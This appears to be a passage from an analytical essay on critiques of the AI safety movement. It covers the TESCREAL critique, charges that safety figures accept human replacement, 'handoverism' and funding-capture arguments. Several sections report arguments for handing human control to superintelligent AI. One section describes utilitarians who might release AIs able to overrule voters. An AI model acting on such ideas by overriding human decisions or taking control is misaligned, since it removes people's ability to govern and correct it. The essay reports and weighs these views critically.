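Yudkowsky would want a ban on superintelligence lifted once somebody knew how to build it safely, and some critics find this the most alarming thing about him. They accept that the founders loved technology but object to the future the founders hoped it would bring, which they think has little or no place for people as they are now.

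These critics use words such as "replacement" and "extinction" for different futures. In one, machines kill everybody and carry on alone. In another, people gradually turn themselves into something else. In a third, people live on in comfort while an AI makes the important decisions. Someone who wants one of these futures may be horrified by the others, so a quotation about one is weak evidence of what the speaker thinks about the rest.

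### The TESCREAL bundle

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the best-known version of the criticism in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists, like Extropians, hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven form one bundle, that this bundle descends from Anglo-American eugenics, and that much of the drive to build AGI comes from it.

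Part of the critics' case is that the same people appear in both transhumanist and AI safety circles. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both read the Extropian mailing list, and *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* (Crary, 2026) traces similar links to effective altruism. The philosopher Toby Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006 and was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009, the year he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. They named their movement two years later. The links are real, but they mainly show who was talking to whom, and the Extropian list's readers also included the founder of WikiLeaks.

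The other part of the criticism is that people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up share a goal, a universe full of posthuman minds, and disagree only about how to reach it alive. Ozy Brennan partly agrees in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay mostly hostile to the concept. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both take elections for granted. The comparison also shows the limits of the concept, because voters need to know what the parties disagree about. Yudkowsky wants to shut down the kind of project that Andreessen invests in.

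Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven.

The argument about eugenics begins with Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and who was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by influencing who had children, and some governments sterilised people by force. The transhumanists of the 1990s wanted individuals to decide for themselves, so coercion, the most notorious feature of eugenics, did not survive in the later movement.

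Even so, the habit of ranking some kinds of people as defective may have survived. In Truthdig, Torres quotes Yudkowsky wondering whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once transhuman children are possible, and comparing it to deliberately having a "very crippled child". Yudkowsky was raising a moral question and did not propose a law. But the usual transhumanist defence, that people may do as they like with their own bodies, does not cover a judgment about which children other people should have.

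### A former longtermist

Torres, like Yudkowsky, is a convert who once believed much of this and therefore knows the literature as a former insider. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) recalls a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk saying in 2019 that effective altruism was "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at the time, but more or less agreed a few months later.

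Brennan thinks Torres went from one extreme to the other. In 2021 Torres wrote that technology was far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it, and proposed "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan answers that for most of history only half of all children lived to fifteen, compared with 96 per cent today, and that many disabled people would die without modern equipment. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated their view. If Torres meant it literally, then one of Yudkowsky's fiercest critics is much closer to Thiel's picture of a Luddite than Yudkowsky is. Even so, Torres could be wrong about innovation and right about what Yudkowsky wants.

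The two also disagree about longtermism. Torres argues that anyone who cares mostly about trillions of possible future people will be willing to neglect or harm the living. Brennan replies that the underlying disagreement is about facts, since a person who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it whether or not future people count. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan suggests that a longtermist with no larger worry should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists do not campaign for one, because they think AI and engineered pandemics are more dangerous.

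### Whether safe AI would also end the species

In autumn 2026 Torres turned the criticism on AI safety itself. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, calls the aims of the field, "as traditionally conceived", broadly "pro-extinctionist". The argument has several steps:

- The early transhumanists wanted to become posthuman and fill the universe with happy minds, which would require very powerful technology.
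- They noticed that the same technology could kill everyone. The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000 to give up whole fields of research, but that would have meant giving up the posthuman future as well.
- Bostrom then defined existential risk so that never reaching that future also counts as a catastrophe.
- An "aligned" superintelligence is one that does not cause an existential catastrophe, so it must be one that creates the posthuman utopia.

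Torres is right about Bostrom's definition, but the last step of the argument does not follow. A superintelligence that cured diseases and left people free to decide the rest would preserve humanity's potential without creating a utopia of uploaded minds. Most researchers also mean something simpler by alignment. They would count trying to stop a chatbot from lying as alignment work, whatever the person doing it thinks of uploading.

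Torres's evidence about individuals is stronger. It relies on a distinction between "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, and "final extinction", in which it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares warn the public about extinction but care only about preventing the final kind. They would count posthumans as part of humanity, so they could regard the disappearance of our species as a success.

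In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) qualifies this criticism in the movement's favor. AI successionists believe that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs and should inherit the world even if people die out. Torres writes that many in the movement reject this because they want posthumans to be "transformed versions" of human beings. They hope to merge with machines or upload their minds so that they can live in that future themselves.

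If everyone chose to become posthuman over five hundred years, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but nobody need have died of it. Torres, who values the species as an end in itself, would still count that as a loss. But most people who hear "human extinction" imagine a violent end, more like soldiers clearing a village than its people moving to the city.

It is harder to say whether the choice would be free. Torres expects ordinary humans to be sidelined and eventually eliminated, because they would use resources that their more capable descendants wanted. People who kept their old bodies would have to compete with much cleverer minds for land and energy. They could refuse to change only if they kept enough property and power to live as they liked, and if they could have children like themselves. Yudkowsky said he could see the case for letting a living person choose eternal youth without "brain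 upgrades". If such people had only transhuman children, the human species would end with them even though nobody had been forced to change.

### Utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a different accusation in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He worries about total utilitarians, who want to maximise well-being regardless of which species enjoys it. In their view, if AIs can feel and can produce more happiness than people from the same amount of energy, resources do more good when AIs have them.

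Hendrycks takes his main example from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom. They call beings of this kind "super-beneficiaries" and argue that a world full of them would contain far more well-being in the long run than one full of life as we know it. They also describe a compromise in which the AIs get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent, a share Hendrycks compares to a terrarium. He reports that Bostrom's institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the risk to all intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans. Under this distinction, if people died out and happy AIs took over the universe, that would be a disaster for humans but not for intelligent life as a whole.

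An example with invented numbers illustrates why the compromise does not satisfy Hendrycks. Suppose a civilisation run by happy AIs would contain 100 times as much well-being as one under human control. Reserving 0.01 per cent of it for people would barely reduce the total, so a utilitarian who could arrange everything would have little reason to object. But suppose the only choice is between human control, with survival guaranteed, and a handover that has a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone and producing nothing of value. The handover has an expected value of 0.05 × 100, or 5, compared with 1 for human control, so a strict total utilitarian should choose the handover. Hendrycks thinks real choices may look more like this one because nobody can control the outcome precisely.

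He imagines a public that votes to keep humans in charge of everything. Utilitarians might call this "lock-in", the permanent loss of a much better future, and release AIs that could overrule the voters.

A total utilitarian has a good reply in Bostrom's old argument that safety is worth a very long delay. Keeping humans in control for another thousand years would use up about a millionth of a future that lasts a billion years, and in that time researchers might find out whether AIs feel anything. The reply fails only if human control would be permanent or if humans would destroy themselves while in control, and an impatient utilitarian may accept either claim too easily.

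Hendrycks's evidence that such people run AI companies is weaker than his argument about what they might do. He cites the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they think AIs will be fitter to survive. These figures are one researcher's guesses about AI professionals in general, but Hendrycks uses them to support a claim about leaders. A person can also think AIs morally superior without being a utilitarian.

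Hendrycks also lists ties between Anthropic and effective altruism. In 2016, Dario Amodei shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties show that the company's leaders know effective altruism well, but not what any of them would do with the voters' decision. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction.

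His most direct evidence comes from two people connected with Forethought, a think tank that studies AI governance. Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they would be more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, although, as Hendrycks notes, Davidson was comparing AI with a single human dictator, not a democracy. Both were writing about who should rule, and neither called for human extinction in these passages.

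Some effective altruists took the article seriously. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on their forum, called it well informed and warned that the movement would lose credibility if it could not answer the criticism. Hendrycks's proposed solution may worry people more than his criticism does. He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the government could block the influence of utilitarians inside the companies, which would require officials to judge employees by their moral philosophy.

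### What named people have said about being replaced

A few people have said publicly whether they would accept the end of humanity for the sake of something better. Their answers and conditions vary.

| Person | What they said | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000–01 | Extermination by a superintelligence might be a goal that humanity could share | Every superintelligence would kill everyone |
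| Yudkowsky, 2024–25 | He would trade all of humanity for "godlike things" | There is no other way, it works reliably, and the new minds care about one another and have fun |
| Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning | Human extinction would be "OK" | Humans are holding the universe back |
| Elon Musk, October 2026 | Spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" | None given |

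Yudkowsky's early and recent statements both allow for a world without people, but he has become much more selective about what should replace them. In the old passage, he would have taken some comfort in almost any superintelligence. He now requires that the successors care about each other and enjoy being alive. Truthdig quotes him telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind being replaced by a better organism and was "concerned that the organism won't be better". He thinks an AI built with present methods would be a terrible successor, so his willingness to accept a good one gives him no reason to tolerate the AI companies.

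Yudkowsky also insisted that humanity does not face the trade he described. Torres concludes that he and Soares "don't actually care about whether our species goes extinct", but this goes beyond the quotation. Someone who would sacrifice something only if there were no other way presumably regards the sacrifice as a loss. The answer does confirm part of the charge, because Yudkowsky accepts that some benefit could outweigh human survival, and many people who support his ban probably do not.

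Torres emphasizes another remark most, in which Yudkowsky imagined that one might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park. Yudkowsky seems to have been talking about where people would live, although the remark sounds like a massacre out of context. He had just described people as "beings of light" in a computing fabric powered by the Sun, and he suggested the park as something people might want for sentimental reasons. Most voters would find this vision strange enough to reject, even if it involves no killing.

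Sutton and Google's Larry Page do not belong to the AI safety movement. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise both men in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on their book's website, for treating the loss of humanity as an acceptable side effect of progress. They would have had no reason to criticise them if everybody in the bundle shared one goal. The two sides disagree partly about whether humans matter more than digital life, and partly about whether the machines that come out of the race would have lives worth anything.

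Musk, who took humanity's side against Page in 2015, appears to have moved in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky. Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk's bootloader post to mean that AI should replace our species. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. Musk did not say that people should die, but he gave them no further role.

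### Handing over control

By the end of 2026 the argument had largely shifted from whether AI should replace humans to whether it should rule them. "Handoverism" is the view that people should survive but let an extremely capable AI direct their future. It has more supporters in the AI safety movement than human extinction does, and critics have been able to quote those supporters stating it plainly.

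*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) distinguishes the view that humans may be replaced from the view that AI will rule them. Ruxandra Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, had overheard people say that humans could disappear if something better took their place, but she thought this view was uncommon. She heard much more often that a benevolent AI would end up ruling everyone, and that this was one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but thought it was much better than everyone dying.

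The blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist, has defended a version of the idea. He wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent. Alexander also helped with *AI 2040*, a plan by well-known AI safety researchers that ends with people handing power to trustworthy AIs. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, he wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

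Torres takes the letter as further evidence that Alexander is a pro-extinctionist, but it says only that he does not want a permanent ban. Torres's objection to *AI 2040* is better. Torres argues that *AI 2040* gives too little thought to how a world run by people would become one run by AIs when nearly everybody opposes the change. Torres's estimate of the number of opponents, approximately the whole population of the Earth, is rhetorical, but it is hard to believe that most voters would agree to permanent rule by a machine.

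Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that the movement is too close to the AI companies and has become "too open to handing the future to AI", and wants humanists to lead instead. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says that support for such a handover is mainstream among effective altruists, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it, with more support inside the companies. That estimate is rough, and it cannot be compared with Critch's, which was a guess at how many people would accept extinction.

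Amodei became the centre of the dispute on 25 November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a clash between AI leaders over whether people should willingly step aside. According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), the report relied on unnamed sources who described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give superintelligent systems some decision-making power. The report also mentioned a slide, several years old and disclosed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

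Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. An old slide and anonymous sources are weak evidence of what a company now intends. However, the denial does not rule out a handover by democratic means, which voters could in principle choose. Williams does not believe Amodei, and thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from his essays and from more explicit statements by other company leaders. Garrison Lovely objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that can replace human workers.

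The idea of a handover to superintelligent AI goes back at least to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition of 2004, which he no longer wants anyone to try with existing methods. Others in the movement object to the handover itself as well as its risks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that he thinks most AI companies know people do not want a handover but have no better plan for what happens after superintelligence. He considers the alternatives he has looked at worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence.

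## Whether money, careers and new members have changed the field

Williams also complained, in November 2026, that effective altruists had become "too tied to the AI industry to stop it". A year earlier David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, had described many of the same donors as a rich network that pays to make people afraid of AI. Both critics think money has moved the field away from where it began, but in opposite directions, and they could be right about different groups. According to the paid-alarm argument, organisations funded to warn about AI need the danger, and the restrictions, to last. The capture argument is that salaries, shares and donations from AI companies make the field too gentle with those companies.

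### The paid-alarm argument

Andreessen (2023) compared the campaign to regulate AI with Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought drink was wicked and bootleggers supported because it was good for business. In his comparison, the bootleggers of AI are company heads who want rules that keep out competitors. He thought some of the Baptists had a financial interest too, and Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, quotes him describing them as "paid to be doomers".

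Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, described in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* how this could happen to an honest person. Somebody makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI, gets attention, praise or some other reward for it, and then makes a stronger one. After a few such remarks, backing down is hard because people feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said in public.

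An organisation also has to pay its staff. Its donors give money to reduce a danger and would presumably stop if the danger passed, so the staff have a reason to be slow to notice that it has passed. If the law they ask for needs inspectors and advisers, they are the obvious people to hire, and they would then have a reason to defend the law because their jobs depend on it. The American charity March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio. After a vaccine ended the epidemics, it took up birth defects and did useful work, and nobody had to lie for it to continue.

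Sacks went much further, claiming that the money had turned a whole country against AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that worry about AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. She puts their combined spending at over $1 billion.

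Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the spending had worked. In it, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm. China and the United States differ in too many ways for that gap to measure the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, who defends effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' worries. If the donors had shaped American opinion, more Americans would probably repeat what the donors say.

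Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a narrower charge from the left, that the money mostly supports a small, self-selecting community with its own conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Effective altruists claim to fund problems that are important, neglected and tractable. According to Jacobin, AI safety is no longer tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI, or neglected, because Anthropic, which the magazine considers a leading safety organisation, went public at a value of around $1.5 trillion. The lack of a plan is a real difficulty for people who fund technical research, but Anthropic's valuation reflects what investors paid for a company that sells AI models, not what was spent on making them safe.

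### The capture argument

The capture argument begins with effective altruists who took jobs at AI companies because they thought AI safety was one of the most important problems in the world. The companies became enormously valuable, and employees paid partly in shares became rich. Some now give to safety organisations, including ones that evaluate the donors' own employers. Even if donors give no instructions, a director who hopes for another grant may cut the harshest paragraph from a report, and a young researcher who hopes for a job at Anthropic may avoid writing such criticism at all.

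The sums became very large in November 2026. Shultz (2026) writes in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that Anthropic now employs new billionaires and multimillionaires who are effective altruists or at least curious about the movement. If employees gave away shares worth one per cent of a $1.5 trillion company, the gifts would total $15 billion, about thirty times what Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, granted for all long-term risks in 2025. A group that depended on such gifts and campaigned for a ban would be in an awkward position, since a ban would presumably reduce the value of the shares and therefore the group's income. The listing could help avoid this problem, because donors can sell publicly traded shares and give cash, which keeps its value whatever a regulator does to Anthropic.

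According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, invested early in Anthropic, before the listing.

Salaries influence the field in the same direction. Some employers now offer technical safety researchers starting pay of about $1 million a year, including shares. One researcher who left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to join Anthropic promised to live in a way that would make it easy to resign or to cope if the shares collapsed, but admitted that some risk of distorted judgment remained. A reader asked why someone whose work might show that a model was unsafe should accept shares in the company.

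Other researchers join AI companies for the computing power. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university computer science department can afford. The companies also keep their best models closed to outsiders. Researchers who want to study the most advanced systems therefore depend on a company's goodwill, even if they own none of its shares.

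In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) describe a kind of capture that requires no payment. They argue that talk of a distant superintelligence suits AI companies because it does not threaten their profits, which are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everybody. Meanwhile, a company can point to its safety research and avoid questions about the harm its products do now. This is a fair criticism of a field that only studies how to align future systems, but it does not fit the campaign for a ban, because a law against building the next generation of models would immediately cost the companies a great deal of money.

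### From a blog to a million signatures

For most of its history the field had too little money for either argument to apply. In 2011 the Singularity Institute's offices were four apartments in Berkeley. Rao, an outsider who has known many of the people involved for almost twenty years, recalls in *EA Safety* (2026) that the rationalist community started as a personal blog in about 2006 and grew into a "powerhouse institutional landscape".

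The grants show how fast this happened. Loi and colleagues count $336 million from Open Philanthropy for research on AI alignment. Jacobin reports that in 2025 alone the same funder gave nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million to long-term and existential risks, which include pandemics but are mostly AI. Global health and development received about $150 million. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. He was describing the whole movement over a long period, while Jacobin was describing one funder in one year, so both may be right.

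Nobody keeps a membership list, and the people who now work or campaign on AI risk arrived by at least four routes.

In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Few of them would call themselves transhumanists because they signed it.

Effective altruism grew steadily until Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and Robinson says the movement is growing again. Some members joined for other causes and took up AI later. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told the news agency AFP that he at first found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thinks he was totally wrong.

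Open Philanthropy paid for fellowships that put people in government offices. One fellow joined Senator Martin Heinrich's staff in 2022, and the following year Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues see this as a direct channel of influence, but they do not show that the fellow changed the senator's mind.

By September 2026, more than a million people had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute organised that March. Signing takes a few seconds, so the count measures sympathy better than membership. The declaration's backers included a teachers' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Protest groups such as the ones Elmore works with also recruit people who have never read Bostrom.

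The newcomers have changed how the field works. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the early members believed that a small group of very clever people could save the world as quietly as possible, without asking permission. They feared that publicity would start a race, but the article argues that their silence left room for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals. According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, people worried about lesser harms than extinction took over the term "AI safety", and some of the original members call these newcomers Luddites while others want them as allies.

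Neither incentive argument explains why teachers and churchgoers sign a declaration. They receive no safety grants, and most own few or no Anthropic shares. Donors helped pay for the campaign that reached them, but the signers already had their own reasons to dislike where AI was going.

### Five organisations and their money

The table includes Anthropic for comparison because the capture argument is largely about people in the movement who depend on the company. Daniel Kokotajlo started the newest organisation, the AI Futures Project, after leaving OpenAI in 2024.

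| Organisation | Aim at founding | Aim in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute) | Build a superintelligence, soon specified as a Friendly one | An international halt to work on smarter-than-human AI | Donations, with large gifts from Open Philanthropy and Buterin |
| Future of Life Institute (2014) | Reduce existential risks, above all from AI | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it | About $665 million in cryptocurrency from Buterin in 2021 |
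| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Find the causes where donations do most good | The same, with most of its 2025 grants going to long-term risks | Moskovitz's fortune |
| Anthropic (2021) | Build AI under tight controls | Build AI, while its chief executive asks the whole industry to slow down | Investors and customers |
| AI Futures Project (2024) | Forecast advanced AI and warn about its risks | The same | Donations and grants |

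The pattern of funding fits the capture argument quite well. The two older groups that want a prohibition have received large gifts of cryptocurrency, whereas Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, funds an organisation that Roytburg describes as taking a more technical approach, including alignment research at AI companies. Open Philanthropy did give MIRI $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, but each grant covered two years, so both had run out by the time MIRI began campaigning for a halt.

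However, the dates weaken a simple version of this argument. Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI four years before Anthropic existed, so it already preferred working with the companies when there were no Anthropic shares to protect. Moskovitz may have both invested in Anthropic and funded research inside careful companies because he believed in such companies.

The argument that people warn about AI because they are paid to does not fit MIRI's early years well. When Yudkowsky decided in 2002 that he did not know how to build a superintelligence safely, the Institute's donors, who did not yet include Thiel or Tallinn, were paying him to build one. Telling donors that the machine they were funding would have killed them was a financial risk. The argument fits MIRI better now that it has spent many years asking for donations to deal with the same danger.

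### Leaving before the shares vest

The prospect of losing shares has not kept every employee quiet. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Goertzel (2026) says in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, or become his outright. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks this probably cost him millions of dollars. In 2024, Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

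Goertzel is unimpressed by Coxon's resignation. He first took it for the story of a programmer alarmed by his own work. After looking into it with his son, he concluded that Coxon had held these views before joining either company, and that effective altruists had helped him choose the timing and the message. Goertzel has argued with this community since 2008 and builds AGI himself, so he is hardly neutral. But if he is right about Coxon's earlier views, Coxon's alarm is poor evidence that something inside Anthropic would frighten an open-minded visitor. It is better evidence against capture, since he kept his views through two highly paid jobs.

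The resignation is also evidence against the idea that people warn about AI for the money. Goertzel says that more than a hundred million people saw Coxon's announcement within a day, and fame can lead to speaking fees and a job at a nonprofit. But few nonprofits would pay enough to make up for millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. A researcher with Coxon's skills can almost always earn more by building AI than by warning about it, so money alone gives such people little reason to exaggerate the danger. Campaigners and fundraisers may have more financial reason to exaggerate, because they don't have job offers from Anthropic.

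A few resignations cannot show how common this courage is, because employees who keep quiet until their shares vest do not announce it, and neither do those who slowly persuade themselves that their employer is the careful company.

The letter from the 1,300 employees is weaker evidence, because signing it required much less sacrifice. They asked the government to slow all the companies down together, which could help whichever company was ahead. Wang (2026) attributes the letter to a network in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the Stanford Review. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang connects Guidelight to effective altruism through its leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, and Encode through its donors.

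The connections are real, but they do not show that money produced the opinions. Wang notes that Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund, but Hedley started there in 2024, two years after FTX collapsed. In 2017, Amodei had hired Hedley to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, Hedley proposed preventing an arms race by forming a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. So Hedley was arguing for cooperation between the companies nine years before the letter, to an employer with other priorities. Adler had previously worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and is an unlikely place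 to learn to fear technology.

Many people stood to gain a lot from Anthropic's listing, so it was a good time to check whether critics had gone quiet. Three weeks before the listing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He also judged a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so many state laws. The same post covers a reply from Amodei to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor. A donor with shares in the company was therefore helping to fund an organisation that argued with it in public. Capture may still affect which criticisms people make, since it is easier to attack the details of Anthropic's bill than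 to say that Anthropic should not exist.

### Organisations that closed or changed course

The closure of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 reveals little about its motives, because the Institute did not choose to close. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money, and then declined to renew its staff's contracts. A voluntary closure would have been more informative, since warnings about AI were easier to fund than ever. If organisations gave those warnings mainly to earn a living, they should almost never close or give up what they were doing.

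MIRI is a more useful case. After some two decades of work on the theory of how to make a superintelligence safe, it put this research second to policy and public communication in 2023. It told its donors that the research they had paid for was unlikely to succeed in time, which few research institutes do. But a group that has failed to solve a problem and still needs an income may benefit from campaigning against it, as the March of Dimes might have done if nobody had found a polio vaccine. One would expect this change from honest people who had lost hope, and also from an organisation that wanted to survive.

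### People who already agreed

Much of the apparent effect of money may be selection, meaning that people join groups they already agree with. Suppose that 10,000 people graduate in machine learning and 1,000 of them think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. If 20 per cent of the worried graduates and 1 per cent of the others join safety nonprofits, the nonprofits gain 200 worried recruits and 90 unworried ones. Before anyone has drawn a salary, about 69 per cent of the recruits think catastrophe is likely, compared with 10 per cent of their graduating class.

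Hiring also affects what company staff believe. People who think that building AGI is indefensible mostly do not apply to Anthropic, so its staff would view the company more favorably than MIRI's staff do even if none of them owned shares. People who play down the risks also have interests at stake. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, is not worried about extinction and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Sacks has launched his own political fund to spend on AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anyone who discounts Hinton's and Bengio's warnings because safety groups might benefit should discount LeCun's and Sacks's reassurances by at least as much.

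One way to separate selection from incentives is to survey people whom neither side pays. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Researchers who care about the subject may have been more likely to respond. Even so, if the fear existed mainly because of funding from Moskovitz and Tallinn, far fewer of these researchers should share it.

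Another way to look for change is to follow the same person over time. Alexander found a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others about reducing the danger from superintelligence. Amodei had no job in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. This is strong evidence against the idea that he invented the danger to sell a product or to burden his competitors with regulation. Alexander is a prominent member of the community he is defending, but anyone can check the date on the record.

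Selection explains Brandes's case less fully, because he was sceptical when AI became one of the movement's major causes and only later came to agree. He does not work on AI safety, so a salary can hardly be the reason. He may have heard good arguments or grown used to what his friends believed. Approval is an incentive too, and in a small community it can be stronger than money. One effective altruist who wants AI to develop faster complains of a strong backlash from other members, as if slowing it down had become "sacred".

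Amodei's later career shows that people's opinions may not reveal whether money has influenced their actions. In 2017, as an employee working on safety at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to persuade them to cooperate. In 2026 he was still saying this, but he now headed one of the companies in the race. Money had not changed his belief in the danger. It is harder to say whether he would have kept building more powerful models if his company, its investors and many of his friends had not depended on it.

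## Whether the aims have changed or only the strategy

In 2000 Yudkowsky planned to evade any government that tried to stop his project to build superintelligence. He now asks governments to stop all such projects. He may no longer want superintelligence, or he may still want it and have changed his mind only about when anyone could build it safely. The reasons he and MIRI gave along the way are part of the evidence. The terms of current proposals are also evidence, because only a person who wants superintelligence built someday needs a ban that can end.

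### From solving the problem to stopping the work

In 2008, Yudkowsky planned to solve Friendly AI first and build it afterwards. The plan required nothing from governments, and it was open to Legg's objection that somebody else would finish sooner. For years Yudkowsky saw no law that could prevent this. In the 2016 interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world, and he talked mostly about deregulation. He wanted to make hiring as easy as it was in 1900, reduce the obstacles to building houses, and cut copyright to 28 years.

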